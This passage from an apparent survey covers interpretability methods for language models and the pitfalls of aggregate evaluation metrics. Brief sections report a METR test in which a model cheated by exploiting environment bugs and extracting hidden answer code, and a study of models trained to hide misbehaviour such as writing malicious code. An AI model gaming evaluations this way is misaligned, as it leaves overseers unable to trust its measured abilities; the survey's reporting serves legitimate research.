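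| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Best optimised phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Visual feature 315 | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.44) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.46) |
| Next word "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.28) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.54) |
| Next word "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.45) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.32) |

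The optimised phrases reliably produced stronger activations than the caption phrases, and they corrected some impressions from the captions. Words such as "a" and "and" largely disappeared from the phrases for the visual half, so they had probably appeared in the caption phrases only because captions contain them. In the next-word half, "under an" remained after optimisation, which suggests that this half uses grammar. The "race" neuron responded to motorcycles as well as horses.

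Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation means a better representation of the neuron. The noisy pictures from image networks give reason to doubt this, because they produce very high activations but explain little. It is similarly hard to say what the word "fangs" contributes to a neuron for pizza.

### BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same method on BERT and got unpredictable results. They started each search from a sentence that already activated the neuron strongly, one of the top ten from a large collection. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence turned to gibberish. Many other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not every time.

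They looked for the cause by checking every word in the vocabulary at one position. For one neuron, "hands" gave the highest activation, but the search had given that word a very low weight early on, while it was still mixing words. As the temperature fell, "hands" dropped out, which left the search with three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. A gradient shows only which small changes to the current input would raise the activation, so it gives little help in finding a word that activates the neuron when similar words do not.

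In a related, more successful experiment, Bäuerle and Wexler saved the activations of an entire layer for one sentence, then started from a random sentence of the same length and searched for an input that reproduced them. This often recovered the original words, more fully from the early layers than from the later ones. Some later layers returned "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites", so they seem to encode something closer to meaning than to exact wording. This search probably succeeds where the search on a single neuron fails because a layer supplies hundreds of target numbers per token instead of one.

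In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the input be a real word. They optimised a one-word input for each of 924 randomly chosen neurons. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word in BERT's vocabulary. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. By comparison, "sofa" and "unit" have a similarity of 0.15, and "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

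Baeumel and colleagues interpret the gap as showing that descriptions based on words capture only about 3% of what a neuron can do. But BERT never receives such vectors in use, and the experiment had no regularisation, so the vectors may be the textual counterpart of the noisy pictures. The result is more convincing as evidence against rounding, because it shows on a large sample that we learn almost nothing about a neuron from the nearest word.

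### Reading the strongest real examples

Instead of optimising an input, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text, record a neuron's activation for every sentence, and list the sentences with the highest values. A person then looks for what those sentences have in common. The sentences are real, so they are readable, and a single pass covers every neuron. Some evidence from vision also supports this method. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks, cites an experiment in which natural images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthetic ones did.

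The main objection is that such a list can only show what the collection contains. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by examining neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, which suggested that the neuron detects song titles. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people handling objects, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each list looked coherent enough on its own to support a confident label.

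To see how common this was, the researchers took 624,712 sentences from four collections and represented each one by BERT's last hidden state for the marker at the front of the sentence. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random ones. Some top sets came from a single neuron, and others from a random direction, which combines all 768 neurons with random weights.

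| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators rarely found such patterns in random sentences, so they were not just imagining them. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions in BERT looked just as meaningful as its neurons. In GoogLeNet, by contrast, Olah and colleagues had found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did.

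Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. The four collections also occupy separate regions, so each has a different cluster farthest along a given direction. Unusual sentences add to the effect. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 directions. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

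Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. Within one collection, the frequency of a token rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

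The study covers one vector in a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, and it looks only informally at earlier layers. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of GPT-style models, argues that neurons tied to one particular next word should be less prone to the illusion, particularly when the top examples come from several kinds of text, though the illusion could still occur. Using more than one collection of text is still an easy precaution, and it applies equally to exBERT's search, whose matches all came from a single novel.

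### Concept vectors

Instead of asking what a neuron means, a researcher can start from a concept and look for it in the model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), for image classifiers in 2018. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher

1. collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures;
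2. runs both sets through the network and saves the activations at one layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and takes the vector v at right angles to its boundary as the direction of "striped";
4. computes, for each zebra picture with activations h, the rate at which the zebra score z changes along that direction, ∇z(h) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. If it is positive for 80 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.8. The researcher then repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, because a meaningless direction can score high by chance.

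The method transfers easily to text because none of these steps requires continuous input. The researcher collects sentences instead of pictures and saves hidden states. Bäuerle and Wexler trained such a direction on sentences with "he" and "she", shifted the hidden state of one pronoun along it, and searched for a sentence that would produce the altered layer. In one reconstruction, "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", though they had not changed the hidden state at that word. They found no stronger sign of bias, such as a change to the word "baseball", and the results weren't fully reproducible.

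A concept vector depends on its examples, just as a neuron's label does. If the striped pictures mostly show animals, the vector's direction will partly represent animals. Räuker and colleagues describe two more problems. First, networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent. Second, one direction can represent unrelated concepts depending on the length of the vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn researchers to check such directions on several datasets before using them to remove bias from sentence models.

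### Labelling neurons by concept

Network dissection, a method for image networks from 2017, gives neurons labels automatically. It needs a set of images in which people have marked concepts such as "grass" or "car". A program treats a neuron as "on" wherever its activation exceeds a threshold, then compares those places with the places where each concept appears. The measure is intersection over union:

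IoU = (places where both are present) / (places where at least one is present)

The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels to be combined with AND, OR and NOT, and applied the method to text as well as images. Their text model predicted whether one sentence follows from another.

Suppose a neuron is on for 100 sentences. The word "not" occurs in 80 sentences, and the neuron is on for 50 of them, so the IoU is 50 / 130, or 0.38. The combination "not OR never" occurs in 110 sentences, and the neuron is on for 80 of them, so the IoU rises to 80 / 130, or 0.62. The longer label's higher score suggests that the neuron responds to negation in general rather than to one word.

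Combinations of concepts work well for polysemantic neurons, since "cat OR car" accurately labels a neuron that responds to both. But they also make it easier to fit a label to noise, because a long enough formula can match almost any set of sentences. The method can only find concepts annotated in the dataset. Annotating images requires marking regions, whereas a program can easily label words and parts of speech in text. It can't do the same for irony or a writer's intention.

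A label of this kind at least implies a testable prediction. According to Räuker and colleagues, researchers have used such labels to find unwanted biases and to construct inputs that fool a model by exploiting its polysemantic neurons. In 2023, OpenAI researchers replaced the fixed list of concepts with GPT-4, which wrote a description of each neuron from its activations. Baeumel and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another.

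### Circuits

A label describes when a neuron is active but not how the network computes its activation. Researchers who study circuits try to work out this computation by following the weights between a few neurons. In 2020, Olah and other researchers described a neuron in an image network that detects cars. It receives strong positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part, so researchers can read from the weights that it roughly detects windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an example of how polysemantic neurons arise.

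In a transformer, the influence of one token on another depends on attention weights, which change with every input. A researcher therefore can't read a fixed rule from the connections between two neurons in the same way. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty by studying small models with at most two layers and nothing but attention heads. There they worked out how a model continues "ABABA" with "B", the behaviour from the opening section:

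1. At each token, a head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into the hidden state. The hidden state at "B" then records that "A" came before it.
2. At the final "A", a head in the second layer has a query that matches keys marked "preceded by A". Its attention therefore goes to "B".
3. The same head copies "B" into the prediction.

Researchers call the second-layer head an induction head. A 2022 follow-up found induction heads in larger models too, but the evidence for their role there was mostly correlational. Late that year, another group traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and identified 26 attention heads that take part.

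Such accounts are the most detailed that any method had produced by 2022, and researchers can test them by switching heads off. They are also narrow. The GPT-2 study explained how the model handles one type of sentence, and that model has only 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Räuker and colleagues note that most successes in this line of work concerned toy models and took intensive effort by experts, so the work would have to be automated to be practical.

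### The verdict in 2022

Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They judged a method by whether it helps engineers find and fix faults, which few methods had done outside demonstrations.

They complained mainly that researchers treated hypotheses as conclusions. If someone thinks an optimised picture looks like a dog, the claim that the neuron detects dogs is still only a guess. A better test is to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron and then check. They thought it would be better still for one group to plant a flaw in a model and another to look for it with the method under test, much as Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts to test salience maps.

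Critics also complained of cherry-picking. Papers tended to present the neurons that gave good results, so readers couldn't tell how often a method worked. The illusion study is better than most in this respect because it used randomly chosen neurons.

Usefulness to engineers is a demanding standard for a young field, and the survey accepts that some exploratory work is valuable. It also lists successes, including editing individual facts in language models. But its criticism applies to the text methods described here, because neither the phrases produced by optimisation nor the lists of top sentences came with evidence that they helped anyone predict or correct a model's behaviour.

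### Searching over real tokens

Feature visualisation for text improved once researchers stopped optimising vectors and searched among real tokens instead. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a technique that others had developed to make chatbots break their rules. Like HotFlip, the program uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, which it then tests on the model. To keep the text readable, they added a penalty for improbable wording. For a prompt t of n tokens and a neuron with activation a(t), the program maximises

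a(t) − (λ/n) × Σ_i [−log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})]

The sum measures how unlikely the prompt is under the model, and λ sets the weight given to fluency. This penalty serves the same purpose as blurring in image visualisation. Because no single λ suits every neuron, the program keeps eight prompts with different values of λ and lets the user choose between more fluent prompts and those that activate the neuron more strongly.

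One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase alone, and that the misspelling "exmaple" did too, which a researcher would need a very large collection of text to discover. Results varied widely between runs, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts. The neuron was also polysemantic. Activations above 5 came mainly from phrases about examples, but lower ones had many other causes.

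Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, try to reduce the dependence on a lucky start. Their program first builds several groups of prompts from likely next words, then improves each group separately so that the groups don't all converge on variants of one phrase. They report that it consistently outperforms three earlier methods, including that of Thompson and colleagues. A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, which is acceptable for a handful of targets but slow for the thousands that a dataset search can cover at once.

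### From neurons to learned features

ADAPT's targets are not neurons. Since 2023, many researchers have given up on the neuron as the unit of meaning and looked for better directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the hidden states of a model. It converts a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers f, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

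The function σ sets many entries of f to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping ĥ close to h and most entries of f at zero, so each hidden state is approximated by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The method is based on the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which would explain why single neurons are polysemantic. Cardoso and colleagues report that the learned directions tend to correspond to single features more often than neurons do. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that write activating prompts, uses these directions as targets for this reason.

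The autoencoder's directions come without names, and researchers usually name them by reading the top examples from a dataset, so the objection of Bolukbasi and colleagues still applies. A direction whose top examples all concern songs might respond to something else in a different dataset.

Autoencoder features also revived the study of circuits. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how strongly each one excites or inhibits the others. They provide the automation that circuit research lacked in 2022. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which supports the graph. But the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model,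 and Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoids the naming problem by starting from the vocabulary. Its Jacobian lens, described in the previous section, uses a matrix J_ℓ to represent the average effect of a hidden state at layer ℓ on the final layer. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that makes one token more likely, either immediately or later in the text. One calculation therefore gives a named direction for every token, without the collection of examples that TCAV needs for each concept.

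When the researchers suppressed these directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. They then examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. In one that favoured the biases of its own training signal, the readouts included "reward" and "bias", and in one inclined to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". These are the sort of planted flaws that Räuker and colleagues wanted for testing, but such words will seem more revealing to a reader who already knows the flaw. The researchers also state that most of the model's features lie outside the directions the lens can label.

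## Aggregate metrics and what an average hides

An aggregate metric summarizes a model's results on an entire evaluation set in one number, such as the smaller BERT's 93.5% accuracy on SST-2. By contrast, a salience map describes one prediction, and a list of top sentences describes one neuron. Every aggregate metric leaves out some information, and people who average the same results in different ways can disagree about which model is better.

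### Right and wrong labels

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. Suppose an invented classifier looks for toxic comments in a set of 1,000, of which 50 are toxic. A confusion matrix counts each combination of correct label and prediction:

| | Predicted toxic | Predicted harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 940 |

The classifier's accuracy is (30 + 940) / 1,000, or 97%, but a program that labelled every comment harmless would reach 95% without finding any toxic ones. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish the 20 missed comments from the 10 false alarms.

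F1 focuses on the toxic class. Let TP be the toxic comments the classifier found, FP its false alarms and FN the toxic comments it missed. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 30 / 50 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.67

The program that labels everything harmless gets an F1 of 0. But F1 leaves out the 940 harmless comments that the classifier labelled correctly, and the score would be the same with 20 false alarms and 10 misses. A moderator who worries more about missed threats than about wrongly deleted jokes needs to see precision and recall separately.

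With several classes, macro-averaging computes F1 for each class and takes the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all classes before computing F1, so common classes dominate. Here the F1 for harmless comments is 0.98, which makes the macro average 0.83. The micro average is 0.97, which equals the accuracy, as it always does when every example has exactly one label and one prediction.

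The confusion matrix keeps everything these formulas use. It still doesn't show which comments the classifier got wrong, or how confident it was.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that labels 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each. If the model is well calibrated, about 700 of them should be toxic.

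To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a program sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into bins. With n_b predictions in bin b, out of N in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a model's predictions fall into two bins of equal size. In the first, the average confidence is 0.9 and 80% of the predictions are right. In the second, the average confidence is 0.6 and 65% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful, since a classifier that gives every example a probability of 0.5 on a balanced two-class set has an ECE of zero.

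Liang and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy of the 30 models in their study, at 81.5%, but its ECE was 0.286. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would have hidden this calibration error.

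### Generated text

A translation or summary can be right in many different wordings, so researchers usually compare it with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, measures how much of the output also occurs in the reference. Let p_n be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where a repeated sequence counts no more often than the reference contains it. The usual version goes up to four words:

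BLEU = BP × exp[(log p_1 + log p_2 + log p_3 + log p_4) / 4]

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE, the measure by which Tenney and colleagues picked out T5's faulty summary, started from the opposite direction:

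ROUGE-N = (n-word sequences of the reference that also occur in the output) / (all n-word sequences of the reference)

Neither measure accounts for meaning. If the reference is "the film is not good", the output "the film is good" contains four of its five words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.8. "This movie is bad" shares only the word "is" and gets 0.2, although it is the better answer.

### Averages over examples, groups and tasks

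Averages enter an evaluation at three levels. Accuracy averages over examples, a group average first computes a score for each group of examples, and a benchmark average combines the scores of whole tasks. At every level the result has the form

score = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K

where s_k is the score on the k-th part and the weights w_k add up to 1.

Take an invented evaluation set of 900 plain reviews and 100 reviews with a negation such as "not good".

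| | Plain (900) | Negated (100) | Overall accuracy | Unweighted group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 86.0% |

Model A has the higher overall accuracy, and Model B has the higher group average. Overall accuracy gives reviews without a negation a weight of 0.9 and reviews with one a weight of 0.1, so it predicts performance in use only if one in ten of the reviews the model meets in use also contains a negation. The group average weights both kinds at 0.5, which treats them as equally important however often they occur.

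If w is the weight on negated reviews, A scores 95 − 35w and B scores 92 − 12w. The two scores are equal at w = 3/23, or about 13%. A company that expects negation in 20% of its reviews should therefore prefer B, if the figures for the 100 negated reviews are reliable enough.

The group average also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If the evaluator splits the plain reviews into nine groups of 100, the unweighted average over all ten groups equals the overall accuracy, and A leads again. Whoever defines the groups therefore also sets the weights, so equal weights are no more neutral than any others.

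Real averages hide similar gaps. Liang and colleagues measured how well models predict tweets, using bits per byte, where lower is better. The best model, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English.

### HELM and the mean win rate

HELM, a study by Liang and colleagues, tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions, summarising news and classifying reviews. Where possible, it measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency in each scenario. HELM uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for metrics that vary by scenario, such as F1 and ROUGE, so a plain average of accuracy would mix different scales.

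HELM therefore compares models by win rate. For a model m,

MWR(m) = average, over all scenarios and all rival models, of [1 if m scores higher than the rival, otherwise 0]

In HELM, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy. HELM computes a separate win rate for each property. A single combined figure would hide the fact that the rankings can conflict. For example, T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters, was the most toxic but among the three with the least gender bias.

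A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 beat the runner-up by 62.0% to 35.4%, while on HellaSwag it won by only 81.5% to 81.1%.

A more serious objection is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, illustrate this with two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three scenarios. The table adds weaker models that score 9 on every scenario, and its last row includes one more of these than their example does.

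| Models in the comparison | Win rate of 10, 10, 10 | Win rate of 12, 12, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Plus one weaker model | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Plus two weaker models | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The even model overtakes the uneven one because it beats the newly added models on every test, although neither has changed. Perlitz and colleagues found the same effect in the real results of a later version of HELM, which covered 37 models. The top two, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a lower-ranked model. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, since companies often release one model in several sizes with similar strengths. A developer could exploit the effect by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model.

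They also tested how much the ranking depends on HELM's choice of scenarios by drawing 1,000 random samples of the scenarios, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the ranking for each. Neighbouring models near the top swapped places in 22% of cases. By contrast, using a tenth of the examples per scenario barely changed the ranks. Thousands of examples can therefore make the score on each task precise while leaving the overall ranking uncertain, because it is based on only 16 tasks.

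Grouping matters here, as it did with the reviews. HELM sometimes combines several datasets into one scenario. When Perlitz and colleagues counted each dataset separately, the swaps fell to 14%.

### Arrow's theorem and the weakest link

The scores on each task in a benchmark give a ranking of the models, much like a voter's ranking of candidates, so voting theory applies. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The mean win rate violates one of these conditions, which is that the order of two candidates must not depend on a third.

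An alternative is pairwise majority, which places model A above model B if A beats B on more metrics than B beats A. A third model can't affect that comparison, but the results can be circular. If three metrics rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that pairwise majority is still more attractive than the mean win rate when the rankings have certain kinds of structure.

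A model's plain average score doesn't depend on the other models. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, object that averaging may have "created the illusion of progress", and propose several voting rules instead. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that win rates are attractive because a task with unusually large differences in score can't dominate them. But a developer who trains a model specifically for one dataset can raise that model's win rate and also lower the win rate of every rival it overtakes on that dataset.

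An average also lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. *Position* (2026) compares averages with a weakest-link score, which ranks models mainly by their worst result. On HELM Capabilities, a later edition with 22 models and five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by average but twelfth by weakest link, because it scored 0.28 on an olympiad mathematics test. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten scenarios, the two top fives shared no models, although the full rankings had a correlation of 0.89. A high correlation between two rankings is therefore weak evidence that they have the same winner.

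Judging a model by its weakest task isn't obviously fairer than averaging. It puts nearly all the weight on one task, and when a benchmark mixes metrics, that may just be the task with the strictest scale. For example, a good translation can have a low BLEU score.

### BIG-bench and the choice of thresholds

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, handled differences in scale with fixed thresholds. The contributors of each task set a low score, which stands for poor performance, and a high score, which stands for excellent performance. The benchmark then rescales each result and averages over the tasks:

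normalised score = 100 × (raw score − low) / (high − low)

Random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so scores can be rescaled to make 25 the new 0 while 100 stays at 100. A raw score of 70 then becomes 60. Unlike win rates, these normalised scores don't change when another model is added to the comparison. *InstructEval* (2023) says this kind of normalisation preserves the size of differences, but criticises its reliance on experts to decide what counts as poor or excellent.

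The expert's choice of high score can determine which model wins. Suppose model A scores 70 on the four-option task and 20 on a harder one, while B scores 55 and 32. Their normalised scores on the first task are 60 and 40. If the expert considers 40 excellent on the harder task and sets the low score at 0, the models score 50 and 80 there after normalisation, and B wins by 60 to 55 on average. If the expert sets the high score at 100 instead, the models score 20 and 32, and A wins by 40 to 36.

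### Dynascore and the price of a gigabyte

A user may also care about speed and memory, which are measured in different units from accuracy. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that runs submitted models on identical hardware and combines five measurements into one score, the Dynascore: performance, throughput in examples per second, memory use, fairness and robustness. Fairness is based on how often predictions stay the same after a program changes names and pronouns, and robustness on how often they stay the same after it adds typos or paraphrases.

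The Dynascore converts everything into points of performance. The program sorts the models from best to worst performance, looks at each neighbouring pair x_i and x_{i+1}, and computes an average exchange rate for each metric M:

AMRS(M) = average over i of |M(x_i) − M(x_{i+1})| / |perf(x_i) − perf(x_{i+1})|

Dynascore(x) = Σ_M w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

AMRS stands for "average marginal rate of substitution", a term from economics for how much of one good people give up to get more of another. Performance has a default weight of 1/2, and the other four metrics have 1/8 each. Memory is measured as gigabytes saved out of 16, so that a higher number is always better.

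The results for sentiment analysis show how much one model can affect the exchange rate. RoBERTa and T5 differed by 0.54 points in performance and 4.92 gigabytes in memory, which gives a rate of 9.1 gigabytes per point. The other five pairs had rates between 0.04 and 2.7. The average over all six is about 2.4, so saving a gigabyte is worth 0.4 points before weighting. Without T5, the average would have been about 0.7, and a gigabyte would have been worth 1.5 points for the other models.

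Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores change as models are added, and they present the exchange rates as a starting point that users should adjust. A deeper problem is that the rates come from the models developers happened to build, so they may be a poor guide to what users would give up for accuracy.

With the default weights, a sentiment baseline that always gives the same label finished ahead of FastText, a small and fast classifier, by 57.94 to 57.39 overall, even though FastText had the higher performance score, 53.32 to 35.93. The baseline scored 100 on both fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. When Ma and colleagues moved some of the weight from accuracy to throughput and memory, FastText rose from last place to third and displaced T5.

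Models can be compared without an exchange rate between accuracy and resource use. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests either setting a limit on resource use and ranking the models within it by accuracy, or setting a minimum accuracy and ranking the models that reach it by resource use. A phone maker with two gigabytes to spare can use such a list directly. Unlike a weighted score, though, neither method ranks the models that miss the cutoff.

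### One answer, several scoring rules

Before averaging results, an evaluator has to decide how to ask each question and what counts as a success. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of asking multiple-choice questions. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, OPT scored 58.6% and a model from Anthropic 55.8% when the models rated each answer separately, with a correction for how probable the answer was on its own. When the prompt listed all the options and asked for a letter, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%.

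Scoring rules mattered even more in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results:

p(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β (log h − log t)])

The time horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success is 1/2, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a full day of work.

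GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. It analysed the same runs under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
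|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer, the standard rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a different rule would have changed its rank as well as its score.

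### Faulty test items

An average also relies on correct answers being marked correct. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, a model must fix a real software fault, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

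They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named "get_annotation" that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

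OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be around 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so much of the apparent remaining difficulty was probably due to errors in the tests.

The flaws don't affect every model's score equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about this parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty item can therefore raise a model's score because the answer appeared in its training data, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

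OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which apparently has similar trouble. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

### Does a metric explain anything?

On the strict view that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, an accuracy figure doesn't explain how a model works. Many mechanisms can produce an accuracy of 91.5%, and the figure doesn't show which one the model uses. It also doesn't identify which examples the model got wrong, so a developer can't use it to decide what to fix.

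Two aggregate figures can support an explanation if they come from conditions that differ in only one respect. Bastings and colleagues used such a comparison to confirm that their models relied on the planted tokens, and Transluce used one to show that missing software packages had limited GPT-4o's performance.

In these cases, the explanation comes from the design of the comparison, and the metric supplies a measurement that no single example could. A result from HELM is less clear-cut. On NarrativeQA, which tests understanding of stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% when the evaluators added harmless changes such as typos. The drop shows that the model's answers depend on surface form. But HELM takes the worst result over several versions of each question, so part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, and the total doesn't show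 which changes lowered the score.

Model A's scores of 95% and 60% show that it does worse on reviews with a negation, which its overall accuracy hid. The scores don't show that negation causes the difference, because those reviews may also be longer or contain rarer words.

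## Slicing evaluation data by a stated attribute

Model A's scores of 95% on plain reviews and 60% on negated ones are slice metrics, since each covers only examples that share an attribute. Before anyone can compute them, somebody has to decide which reviews count as negated and write the decision down as a rule. This rule is the slicing function:

s(x) = 1 if example x has the attribute, otherwise 0

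The slice consists of every example in the evaluation set with s(x) = 1. If c(x) is 1 when the model's prediction for x is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

accuracy on the slice = Σ s(x) c(x) / Σ s(x)

where both sums run over the whole evaluation set. An example can belong to several slices or to none. A long review with a negation counts in both the "long" slice and the "negated" slice.

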